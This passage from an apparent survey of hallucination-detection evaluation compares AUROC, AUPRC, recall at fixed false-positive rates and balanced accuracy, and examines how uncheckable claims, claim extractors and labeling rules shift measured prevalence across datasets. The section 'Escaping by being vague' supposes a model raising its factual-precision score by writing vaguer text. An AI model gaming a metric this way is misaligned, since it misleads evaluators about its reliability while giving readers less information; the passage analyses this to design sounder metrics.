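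Both situations occur in practice. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on answers that five vision-language models gave to 4,392 questions about endoscopy images. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any clinical inaccuracy, and 76.5% of MedGemma-4B's answers did. On that model's answers, the detector RadFlag, which checks whether repeated samples agree, had an AUPRC of 73 out of 100 but an AUROC of 37. Wrong answers tended to get lower risk scores than right ones, so reversing the scores would have improved the detector.

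At the other extreme, *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) tests detectors for the token at which a hallucinated passage begins. In its main test set, 265 of 10,985 tokens (2.4%) are such onsets. BERT-CRF, a detector that uses the model's internal states, had an AUROC of 0.895 and an AUPRC of 0.362.

| Text tested | Detector | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
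| Endoscopy answers, MedGemma-4B | RadFlag | 76.5% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Endoscopy answers, MedGemma-4B | SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 76.5% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Endoscopy answers, Lingshu-32B | average token probability | 44.1% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Onset tokens, SmolLM2 | BERT-CRF | 2.4% | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Sorting the table by AUPRC puts a chance-level result at the top and the best ranking at the bottom. Lawal and colleagues account for this by using AUROC as their main metric and treating AUPRC as comparable only between detectors tested on the same model, where the prevalence is the same.

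The onset detector's AUPRC provides information that its AUROC hides. BERT-CRF had an AUROC of 0.90, but at the threshold Gupta and Buscaldi used, its precision was 54% and its recall was 23%, which works out to about 61 onsets found, 52 false alarms and 204 onsets missed. The two metrics can also rank detectors differently. A simpler classifier had a slightly higher AUROC (0.900) than BERT-CRF but a lower AUPRC (0.330). Both results come from a single training run, so the difference in ranking may be noise.

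Gupta and Buscaldi also describe 0.362 as a 15-fold improvement on the random baseline of 0.024. Easy items inflate ratios of this kind. Suppose a test has 50 false claims and 150 true substantive ones, and a detector's AUPRC is 0.40. The baseline is 0.25, so the detector does 1.6 times as well as chance. If the test also included 800 easy true claims, all with lower risk scores than any of the false ones, precision wouldn't change at any level of recall and AUPRC would stay at 0.40. But the baseline would fall to 0.05, so the detector would do 8 times as well as chance.

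So the very easiest claims don't affect AUPRC, but they count in full toward AUROC and do affect the ratio of AUPRC to chance. Sumpter proposes a metric that has the same advantage as AUPRC and is easier to interpret. It is the precision at the threshold where a random positive item and a random flagged item are equally likely to have the higher score. On the mammograms, two classifiers with nearly the same AUROC differed by 13 percentage points on this metric. But like any precision, it still depends on the number of positives per difficult negative.

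The choice of which texts to include can change AUPRC a great deal. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 for a detector of errors in mathematical solutions, about the same as BERT-CRF's. Their AUPRCs, 0.74 to 0.80, are about twice BERT-CRF's. They calculated both metrics only on solutions that contained errors, and they labelled whole erroneous passages rather than just the start of each error. Both choices raise the prevalence of error tokens, which probably explains much of the difference in AUPRC.

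### Is AUPRC better when hallucinations are rare?

Class imbalance is a popular reason for choosing either AUROC or AUPRC. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) calls AUPRC "particularly valuable" for imbalanced data, and *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds it because factual statements often far outnumber hallucinated ones. Gupta and Buscaldi make AUPRC their primary metric, arguing that AUROC can be too optimistic under imbalance.

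McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this reasoning is wrong. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 stating that AUPRC is better for imbalanced classes. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make this claim.

Their mathematical argument starts by writing the two metrics in the same form. Let t be the risk score of a random hallucinated item, F(t) the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and q(t) the share of all items that score above t. Then

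> AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)
>
> AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t)/q(t)

Apart from the fixed factor 1 − π, AUPRC differs from AUROC only in the division by q(t). Because q(t) is small near the top of the ranking, false alarms there lower AUPRC much more than false alarms further down, whereas AUROC weights all false alarms equally.

A list of ten claims shows the consequence. Two of them are hallucinated, and a detector ranks these second and eighth by risk. A better detector might swap one of them with the sound claim just above it:

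| Ranks of the hallucinated claims | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 and 7 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Either swap raises AUROC by the same amount, but AUPRC rises sharply after the swap at the top and barely changes after the lower one. Which behavior is better depends on how people will use the ranking, and depends little on the share of hallucinated claims. If an editor has time to check only the riskiest claim, only the top swap matters. If missing a false drug dose would be a disaster, the editor will set a low threshold and check most of the list, so the lower swap matters more.

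McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows how they will be used, and when missed cases are the main danger. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms do serious harm and fairness between groups isn't a concern. Checking references for fabrications meets the first of the two conditions for AUPRC.

They also prove that AUPRC can favor groups in which positives are common. If one group has very few positives and its scores are well calibrated, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the other group. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, repeatedly choosing the random changes that most improved AUPRC made the ranking in the 1% group worse. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups. On four real data sets the pattern was weaker, and the results were mixed where the two groups had similar shares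 of positives. This suggests that choosing hallucination detectors by AUPRC could favor improvements on topics where the model is often wrong over improvements on topics where it is rarely wrong.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) takes a similar view in medical statistics. It finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and criticizes AUPRC for mixing up how well a model separates the classes with how useful it is. But it adds that no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful.

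Easy claims are still a problem for AUROC. McDermott and colleagues answer the complaint that AUROC is misleadingly high by saying that a metric's level doesn't matter for comparing models, as long as it reflects the right improvements. That is a fair reply about prevalence, but the number of easy claims in the test changes how detectors A and B compare. Their case for AUROC also assumes that, without a particular use in mind, nobody has a reason to value one correction over another. In hallucination detection there usually is a reason, because moving a false date above a true one helps the reader much more than moving it above "she is a person".

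### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. One alternative is to fix the false-positive rate at a tolerable level and report the recall there. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports recall at a 10% false-positive rate alongside AUROC. Its strongest probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.905 on long answers and a recall of 72%. If 5% of entities were hallucinated, precision at that threshold would be only 28%. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use.

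The same AUROC can go with very different recall. In that study, one method reached 0.71 on mathematics problems with 16% recall, and another reached 0.71 on long answers with 39%. The two metrics also ranked a pair of probes differently on mathematics with the larger model:

| Probe | AUROC | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| With fine-tuned adapters | 0.875 | 65% |
| Linear | 0.864 | 69% |

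Some of the missed hallucinations on long answers may not have been hallucinations. A language model with web search supplied the labels, and in a controlled check it wrongly marked 15.8% of unaltered entities as false.

On the long answers, the researchers tested only names, dates and similar spans, not the words in between. This matters because setting the overall false-positive rate doesn't determine the rate on substantive claims. If 80% of true claims are easy and a detector never flags them, an overall rate of 10% means it flags half of the true substantive claims. An overall limit of 1% would reduce that to 5%, but estimating such a low rate takes many more true claims.

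### Balanced accuracy

Many detectors, including most language models used as judges, return a verdict with no score, so there is no ranking to measure. For these, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the average of the accuracy on hallucinated items and the accuracy on sound ones:

> balanced accuracy = (R + (1 − F)) / 2

Like AUROC, balanced accuracy doesn't change with prevalence alone. A detector that flags nothing, or everything, scores 0.5. For a detector with only two possible outputs, balanced accuracy equals AUROC.

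Collot and colleagues consider judges used to compare how often different models misbehave. If a share x of a model's outputs is truly hallucinated, a judge will flag a share Rx + F(1 − x), where R is the fraction of hallucinated outputs it flags and F is the fraction of other outputs it flags. The difference between two models' flagged shares is therefore the true difference multiplied by R − F. Balanced accuracy rises and falls with R − F, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the most of the true difference. In simulations, balanced accuracy picked the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1.

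The advice is less convincing for someone who has to act on the flags. In one example from Collot and colleagues, 83 of 1,000 outputs are violations. One judge finds 63 of them with 133 false alarms, while a more cautious one finds 47 with 69 false alarms. The first has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, and they call it the correct choice. An editor using it would catch 16 more violations but get 64 more false alarms, which may or may not be a good trade.

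Their formula also assumes that the judge has the same false-positive rate on every model, which can fail when models differ in their share of easy claims. Suppose 5% of each of two models' claims are hallucinated, and a judge catches 80% of the hallucinations but wrongly flags 2% of easy claims and 30% of true substantive ones. If 80% of the first model's true claims are easy, the judge flags 11% of all its claims. If 40% of the second model's true claims are easy, the judge flags 22%. The second model appears to hallucinate twice as often because it makes more specific claims.

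### Detectors A and B on every metric

AUROCs alone don't determine the other metrics, so comparing those metrics on A and B requires further assumptions. The table's values are calculated assuming that the risk scores of false claims, true substantive claims and easy claims follow normal curves of equal width, and that 5% of all claims are hallucinated. Balanced accuracy is measured at each detector's best threshold.

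| | A, all claims | B, all claims | A, substantive only | B, substantive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| AUPRC | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Recall at 10% false positives | 58% | 71% | 29% | 24% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 16% | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

On all claims, B scores better on every metric except recall at a 1% false-positive rate. That limit is so strict that neither detector flags many easy claims, so A's better ranking of the substantive claims gives it higher recall. On substantive claims alone, A scores better on every metric.

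B's balanced accuracy of 0.87 is the most misleading number in the table. At the threshold that produces it, B flags 94% of the false claims but also about 83% of the true substantive ones, so it behaves almost the same as the detector that flags every specific claim.

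## How should claims that cannot be checked be counted?

Detector B beat detector A because of easy claims, all of which counted as sound. That is reasonable for "she is a person", which is true, but less clearly right for "she is an inspiring figure", which no evidence could show to be true or false. A tester can count such a claim as sound or hallucinated, drop it from the test, or give it a third label.

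Suppose a test has 100 claims, of which 50 are true, 10 are false and 40 are uncheckable. Detectors C and D each flag 8 of the false claims and 10 of the true ones, but C also flags 12 of the uncheckable claims, while D flags none of them.

| Treatment of uncheckable claims | Prevalence | C, precision | C, recall | D, precision | D, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as sound | 10% | 27% | 80% | 44% | 80% |
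| Count as hallucinated | 50% | 67% | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| Drop | 17% | 44% | 80% | 44% | 80% |
| Third label, worth half a hallucination | 30% | 47% | 47% | 44% | 27% |

Detectors C and D are equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but D scores higher if the tester counts uncheckable claims as sound, and C scores higher if the tester counts them as hallucinated. The two tie if the tester drops those claims.

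A third label doesn't produce a score by itself. The tester can give it a weight, as in the last row, or report that C's 30 flags fell on 8 false claims, 10 true ones and 12 uncheckable ones. A reader can work out all the other rows from those counts, which is the main advantage of keeping the label.

### Uncheckable or just unresolved?

A claim such as "She is an inspiring figure" is uncheckable because no evidence could settle it. Evidence could settle "Her research won the Halden Prize", but a search may find nothing either way, which leaves the claim unresolved. Many evaluation methods treat the two kinds differently, and some of the largest swings in prevalence come from unresolved claims.

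It is also unclear which claims count as uncheckable. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter asks whether it is a hallucination to call a tourist attraction "close" when it is 10 km away. Reiter also describes a basketball report that credited a team's "frontcourt" with most of the damage. Readers disagreed about whether this was true because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two.

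### Three ways to decide what is checkable

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) scores a text only on its checkable claims. A language model reads each sentence with a few neighboring sentences for context. It extracts claims that describe a single event or state in enough detail to identify it in the real world, and skips advice, fiction and opinion. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and a second model compares the claim with up to ten search results.

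Three annotators compared these claims with those from SAFE, an earlier method that extracts everything, and preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments on 120 texts. SAFE's claims included "3.2 is a number" and "Longwood House is a place". The comparison put SAFE at a disadvantage. The instructions asked annotators to choose the list with the least uncheckable content, and Song and colleagues left out SAFE's last step, a relevance check, to save time and money. They also criticize that step for removing checkable claims, as does *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reproducibility study.

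A second human study covered 320 of VeriScore's claims. Given the search results, annotators found 176 supported (55%), 9 contradicted (2.8%) and 135 inconclusive (42%). All of these claims had already passed the filter for checkability, so most of the inconclusive ones were unresolved, though some were too vague to check. Because so few were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class. The pipeline therefore drops uncheckable claims but counts unresolved ones against the text. The share of hallucinated claims depends heavily on that second choice:

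| Treatment of inconclusive claims | Hallucinated | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as sound | 9 | 320 | 2.8% |
| Drop | 9 | 185 | 4.9% |
| Count as hallucinated | 144 | 320 | 45% |

The 45% figure is correct if "hallucinated" means unsupported by the search results, but it is probably far too high if the word means false, because 135 of the 144 unsupported claims were not found to be false. For example, the system marked as unsupported a claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned the two together. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination.

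Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, introduced, only extracts claims and leaves the checking to other tools. It works in three steps:

1. Selection removes uncheckable content. A sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second keeps the number and loses the adjective. A sentence stating that something "could revolutionize transplantation" disappears completely.
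2. Disambiguation looks for sentences with more than one reading. If AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies, perhaps each company did both, or perhaps each did one. When the context doesn't settle the matter, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.
3. Decomposition splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own.

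Metropolitansky and Larson also had three annotators mark which of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a checkable claim. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement began at 0.44 and rose to 0.72 after two practice rounds with discussion. So people start out with different rules but can learn to apply a shared one fairly consistently.

The choice of rule can determine whether a hedged statement counts as a claim. The extraction prompt in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) turns statements with "may be" or "could be" into claims about the underlying association, provided that the association is traceable to reliable sources or consensus. Claimify would probably drop the sentence that Lindqvist's ideas "may well have influenced younger scientists", while this prompt could turn it into a claim to check.

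VERIFY, the third method, keeps more of the doubtful material. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, built it to find prompts that make models hallucinate. It sorts the pieces of a response into types such as facts, claims, instructions, questions and disclaimers, and checks only the first two. "Claims" here include partly subjective statements, for example that the difference between two graphics cards is "relatively small". After up to five rounds of web search, a language model labels each piece as supported, unsupported or undecidable. The response's hallucination score is

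> (unsupported + ½ × undecidable) / √(all pieces checked)

The square root keeps a long response from hiding its errors among many correct statements.

The weight of one half comes from a manual check of 570 undecidable pieces, 57% of which were factual. The share ranged from 51% for Llama 3.1 405B to 68% for GPT-4o, so a weight of one half is about right for the Llama model but too harsh on GPT-4o.

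When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues compare models, they mostly use factual precision, which counts an undecidable piece fully against the model. On the hardest prompts, Llama 3.1 405B scored 68.6%, slightly below the 70B version at 70.1%. The larger model had a lower share of unsupported pieces and would have come out ahead if only those counted as errors, but it had the highest share of undecidable pieces. After reading 30 responses with especially large gaps, they attribute this high share to the model's style. For example, the larger model called a Debian guidebook "a solid foundation", which VERIFY marked as undecidable, while the smaller one called it a guidebook of Debian basics, which VERIFY marked as supported.

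The human study covered 4,467 pieces that VERIFY had extracted as checkable and self-contained. Both annotators agreed with that description for 82.6% of them, so the filter lets through a fair number of pieces that don't fit it. Among the methods tested, VERIFY's scores for whole responses correlated best with the human labels, but Factcheck-GPT was generally more accurate on individual pieces. When a search finds nothing, Factcheck-GPT falls back on the model's own knowledge, while VERIFY answers "undecidable". The human labels had only two values, "factual" and "other", so the study can't show whether VERIFY correctly separates false pieces from unresolved ones.

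### The same answers, four claim counts

Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors with the same language model on the same 396 Copilot answers. DnD, like SAFE, has no instructions for sentences without a checkable claim. The last two columns come from a separate breakdown of each sentence into pieces of information.

| Extractor | Claims | Sentences yielding a claim | Checkable content captured | Uncheckable content left out |
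|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 29,036 | 96.5% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 98.7% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 58.3% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 40.4% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

DnD produced almost four times as many claims as VeriScore, and such differences affect the prevalence of false claims. Suppose the answers contain 1,000 false pieces of information, and each extractor captures these at the same rate as it captures other checkable content, with one claim per piece captured. DnD's list would then contain 922 false claims (3.2% of the list), SAFE's 874 (3.6%), Claimify's 876 (7.0%) and VeriScore's 561 (7.5%). A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate on every list would have 21% precision on DnD's claims and 38% on Claimify's.

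VeriScore and Claimify would give nearly the same prevalence, but VeriScore would miss 439 of the false pieces and Claimify only 124. An extractor can produce a short list of claims because it removed the opinions or because it overlooked facts, and readers can't tell which from the prevalence.

This comparison comes from Claimify's developers, and one of their choices favors Claimify. They left out the sentences it had discarded as ambiguous, so discarding them, its most drastic step, didn't reduce its measured coverage. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap with VeriScore. Claimify found a claim in 94% of the sentences that annotators had marked as containing one, while VeriScore found one in only 68%.

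Researchers still use VeriScore. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses it because it extracts more sensible claims and searches Google rather than Wikipedia, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 as its main metric. Another drawback is that it is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VERIFASTSCORE* that scoring a single response takes roughly 60 model calls and searches, or about 100 seconds. They trained one model to extract and check all the claims together, which was 6.6 times as fast. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, but they trained it on VeriScore's output, so it probably has the same omissions.

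### Flagged for being polite

Chatbots produce many sentences that aren't claims about the world. In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 115 conversations between legal experts and a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on complaints. The chatbot retrieves legal documents before it answers, and a detector is supposed to find statements that lack support.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
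|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% |
| HHEM 2.1 | 27.9% | 98.4% |
| HalluDetect, with Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 80.6% |
| HalluDetect, with GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 94.3% |

LettuceDetect and HHEM, two existing detectors, caught nearly every hallucination but raised more than two false alarms for each correct flag. Anaokar and colleagues blame the false alarms on the chatbot's suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, such as "the doctor should have given the correct medicines". LettuceDetect flagged a question asking whether the user had any evidence. The annotators counted such flags as false alarms, but many would be correct under a rule that counts everything unsupported as hallucinated, because no legal document supports these sentences. Anaokar and colleagues don't report how many false alarms came from such sentences, so it isn't clear how much precision would rise if a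 tester dropped them.

Their own detector, HalluDetect, first lists everything that looks unsupported, then rates each item's severity from 1 to 5 and keeps only those rated 4 or 5. In an answer about consumer courts in Tripura, it rated two unsupported phone numbers 5, the name and location of a state commission 4, and "feel free to ask" 1. This filter removes polite phrases, but it can also remove small factual errors, which can be checked. Reiter argues that severity matters. In a medical summary, for example, wrongly reporting that the patient vomited is worse than wrongly reporting that the patient's wife did. But testing whether a detector can recognize uncheckable claims requires separate labels for severity and checkability.

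The filter is only part of the reason precision improved. HalluDetect also retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did and uses a summary of the earlier conversation, while the other two detectors process one turn at a time. The labels may also favor HalluDetect. Anaokar and colleagues write that annotators used it to flag hallucinations when creating the dataset, but an appendix says that legal experts marked them and doesn't mention the tool.

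### A true detail that the reference lacks

A similar problem affects tests in which each question comes with a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two rules for labeling a model's answer:

- Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if the reference fails to support any claim in it.
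- Under factual correctness, an answer is hallucinated if any claim in it contradicts the reference, or is specific and false.

Suppose the question asks for the capital of France and the reference is "Paris":

| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | sound | sound |
| Lyon | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
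| Paris, which lies on the Seine | hallucinated | sound |
| Paris, an inspiring city | hallucinated | sound |

Valjakka and colleagues focus on the fourth case, a true detail that is absent from the reference. The same definitions also apply to the fifth case, the uncheckable remark "an inspiring city". An answer containing that remark is hallucinated under the rule that requires support from the reference, but not under the rule that counts only specific false claims.

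The test of which rule automatic labels follow in practice used answers to 300 questions from each of three small open models. One annotator labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking things up where the reference wasn't enough. A second annotator labeled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90.3%, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

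Seven language models then judged the same answers, with prompts that stated one rule or the other. The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and had a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini with a short and a structured version of each rule. These are its kappas with the human labels:

| Rule in the prompt | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
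| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The rule made a large difference, while the added structure made little difference or even hurt. GPT-5-mini wrongly labeled 266 of 499 sound answers as hallucinated under the original short faithfulness prompt, compared with 56 under the original structured factual prompt. The number of hallucinated answers it missed rose from 13 to 60. In a separate test, removing the added details from the answers cut the false-positive rate under the faithfulness prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%, which supports the explanation that such details cause many of the disagreements.

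GPT-5.4 followed the faithfulness prompt most strictly. It labeled 297 of the 300 answers from Mistral-7B as hallucinated, while the annotator had labeled 153. A researcher who used those labels to measure a detector's AUROC would have only three sound answers to compare with the hallucinated ones. With the factual prompt, GPT-5.4 labeled 176 as hallucinated. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, with kappas of about 0.7 under either prompt. Llama-3-8B, the weakest judge, missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers even with the factual prompt.

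The factual prompt restates the annotators' rule, so some improvement was likely. If the annotators had labeled for faithfulness, the other prompt might well have done better. The study shows that labels depend strongly on the rule, and Valjakka and colleagues don't argue that factual correctness is always the right one. A detector that checks summaries, for example, may need to catch true details that aren't in the document.

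A study can use finer labels and let readers decide how to count claims that cannot be checked. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compares claims in Google's AI-written search summaries with the pages they cite, and separates "incorrect" claims, which a cited page contradicts, from "omitted" ones, which no cited page mentions. Readers can count both as hallucinated if they are measuring faithfulness to the cited pages, or check the omitted claims against other sources if they are measuring truth.

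### Escaping by being vague

The main objection to dropping uncheckable claims is that it rewards a model for making them. The Lindqvist biography has a factual precision of seven out of eight when its uncheckable claims are dropped. If the model had written that she took her doctorate "at a formative time in her life" instead of in 1987, the score would have risen to seven out of seven, even though the reader would have learned less. The factual prompt of Valjakka and colleagues has the same weakness, because under it a wrong but vague answer is not a hallucination.

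Vague statements can also do harm. The word "close" may badly mislead a traveler without a car. Reiter would count any statement that leads readers to a false belief as a hallucination, even if it is literally true.

Counting every vague claim as hallucinated would overcorrect by penalizing models for admitting uncertainty. Vague claims can often still be checked. For example, "around 1990" is less precise than "1987", but it is true of a doctorate awarded in 1991.

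VeriScore answers the objection by requiring a certain amount of checkable content. It takes the harmonic mean of factual precision and a kind of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. K is the median number of claims in the compared models' responses for that type of task. If K is 20, a response with 16 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.80. A vague response with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, so it scores 0.40.

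Rajendhran and colleagues keep this idea "to prevent models from gaming the evaluation", but their recall counts all checkable claims, supported or not. A response with 20 specific claims, half of them unsupported, would score 0.50 under VeriScore's formula and 0.67 under theirs. Their formula discourages vagueness more strongly, but it also gives some credit for specific errors.

Setting a target number of claims, K, also has problems. Song and colleagues note that it favors long responses and penalizes short, direct ones when other models ramble. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues reject such a target because models differ in how much they write and because more claims don't make an answer more useful. K is the median across the models being compared, so it would fall if they all became vaguer, and a model can still reach it with obvious true claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports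 the number of supported claims directly and adds a separate rating of helpfulness, so that a correct but irrelevant answer doesn't win.

The objection applies mostly to scoring the models that write the text, since they can make it vaguer. A detector can't change the text, but if it extracts its own claims, it can benefit in a similar way by treating difficult claims as uncheckable. Suppose it discards five of the ten false claims in the 100-claim test and flags four of the other five. Its recall is 80% on the claims it kept and 40% on the whole test.

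In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a study of automatic fact-checking, GPT-3.5 wrongly marked many checkable claims as unverifiable, and the researchers had GPT-4 recheck the rejected claims. *RAVE* (2025) judges whether a claim is checkable by whether a search returns relevant and credible evidence, so a poor search could make a checkable claim look uncheckable. The remedy is to settle the list of checkable items before any detector sees it. *ElementCheck* (2026) does this in one comparison by giving a rival method the same set of checkable sentences, so a difference in scores can't come from which sentences each method chose to check.

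## Why do scores differ so much between datasets?

Fixing the list of checkable items in advance makes a comparison on one dataset fair, but the same detector may still look excellent on one dataset and useless on another. Most of these differences have four causes: prevalence, easy items, shortcuts and bad labels. The prevalence of hallucinations affects precision and F1, while easy items can raise AUROC too. A shortcut is a feature that happens to accompany hallucinations in one dataset, such as the prompt's format, so a detector can score well without judging any claim. With bad labels, true answers are counted as hallucinated or false ones as sound.

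### Prevalence across datasets

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four small open models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 50 questions from each of three datasets. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, 93% of the answers counted as hallucinated. So did 74% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and 2.5% on the ARC-Challenge science exam.

The hallucination rate on TruthfulQA depends on how the answers are chosen. It is exactly 50%, not 93%, in *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which takes one true and one false answer to each question from the dataset itself. The table below also uses figures from *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026), which introduces a dataset called TRIVIA+, and from *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska,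 Żelaszczyk et al., 2025). AuthenHallu is the set of real conversations from *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*.

| Dataset | Unit | Who wrote the text | Label rule | Prevalence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | answer | four small models | match with reference answer | 93% | Cherif |
| TruthfulQA | answer | supplied with the dataset | one true, one false per question | 50% | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
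| Natural Questions | answer | four small models | match with reference answer | 74% | Cherif |
| NQ-Open | answer | Mistral 7B | word overlap with reference | 92% | *The Illusion of Progress* |
| NQ-Open | answer | Mistral 7B | language model as judge | 61% | *The Illusion of Progress* |
| ARC-Challenge | answer | four small models | match with reference answer | 2.5% | Cherif |
| HaluEval, questions | answer | ChatGPT, told to hallucinate | set by the instructions | 50% | Chen and colleagues |
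| RAGTruth, questions | answer | six models | human | 29% | Chen and colleagues |
| RAGTruth, questions | answer | Llama-2 7B | human | 52% | Dubanowska and colleagues |
| RAGTruth, summaries | summary | Llama-2 7B | human | 46% | Dubanowska and colleagues |
| RAGTruth, summaries | summary | Llama-3 8B | human | 22% | Dubanowska and colleagues |
| RAGTruth, data-to-text | text | Llama-2 7B | human | 86% | Dubanowska and colleagues |
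| TRIVIA+ | answer | three models | human | 35% | Chen and colleagues |
| AuthenHallu | response | 25 models from 2023 | human | 31% | *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* |
| AuthenHallu | two-response dialogue | 25 models from 2023 | human | 41% | *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* |

The prevalence of hallucinations depends on both the questions and the model that answers them. In RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied material, Llama-3 8B hallucinated in half as many summaries as Llama-2 7B. The rule for labeling an answer as hallucinated matters as much. The two rows for NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, describe the same 3,610 answers labeled by different rules.

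Even the prompt can change the hallucination rate. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that the share of Llama 3.1 8B's NQ-Open answers labeled as hallucinated rose from 57% to 71% when the prompt included five sample questions and answers. The labeling rule counts refusals as hallucinations, and these rose from 4% of answers to 19%, while wrong answers fell slightly, from 53% to 52%.

The high hallucination rate in TRIVIA+ is partly deliberate. Chen and colleagues kept only questions where a commercial model's answer shared very few words with the reference, so that annotators would see more hallucinations for the same effort.

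AuthenHallu comes closer to ordinary use, though it leaves out topics such as storytelling and coding. Its hallucination rate is 31% overall and reaches 60% for questions about mathematics and about dates. Annotators also counted answers that didn't fit the request, such as a description of amphetamines given to a user who asked how to make them. If only conflicts with facts count, the overall rate drops to 20%. The conversations took place between April and August 2023, so the models are old, and OpenAI reported a far lower error rate for GPT-5 in production.

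Cherif's rates are probably less reliable than those based on human labels. The labels appear to come from automatic matching with reference answers, and a correct free-form answer to a TruthfulQA question may not match. On ARC-Challenge, three of the four models have no recorded errors, which is surprising for models this small. A loose matching rule, such as one that accepts any response containing the right option, could explain this.

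Whatever their accuracy, these rates almost completely determine the F1 scores in the study. Cherif set the threshold of six detectors on one dataset and tested them on the others. With thresholds from Natural Questions, the average results were:

| Test data | Prevalence | Average F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 93% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Natural Questions | 74% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
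| ARC-Challenge | 2.5% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

On the two datasets where the detectors seem to do well, they do worse than a rule that flags every answer. Cherif also concludes that class frequency explains the pattern.

### How 150 correct answers raised an AUROC

Easy items also inflated an AUROC in *HalluScan*. The self-consistency detector, which measures how much five sampled answers agree, had its highest AUROC, 0.932, on ARC-Challenge.

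Three of the models made no errors on that exam, so all five hallucinated answers came from the fourth, SmolLM2. On SmolLM2's 50 answers alone, the AUROC was only 0.778. Pooling the models added 150 correct answers and no errors. Since AUROC is an average over the correct answers, the detector's AUROC for the five hallucinated answers against the 150 added ones must have been about 0.98 to bring the overall figure to 0.932.

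The detector's higher score came mostly from comparing SmolLM2's errors with the answers of other models, which were probably more consistent to begin with. The detector did not get better at telling SmolLM2's errors from its correct answers. Five errors are too few to estimate either figure precisely, and they are weak support for Cherif's advice to use self-consistency where hallucinations are rare.

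### Errors written to order

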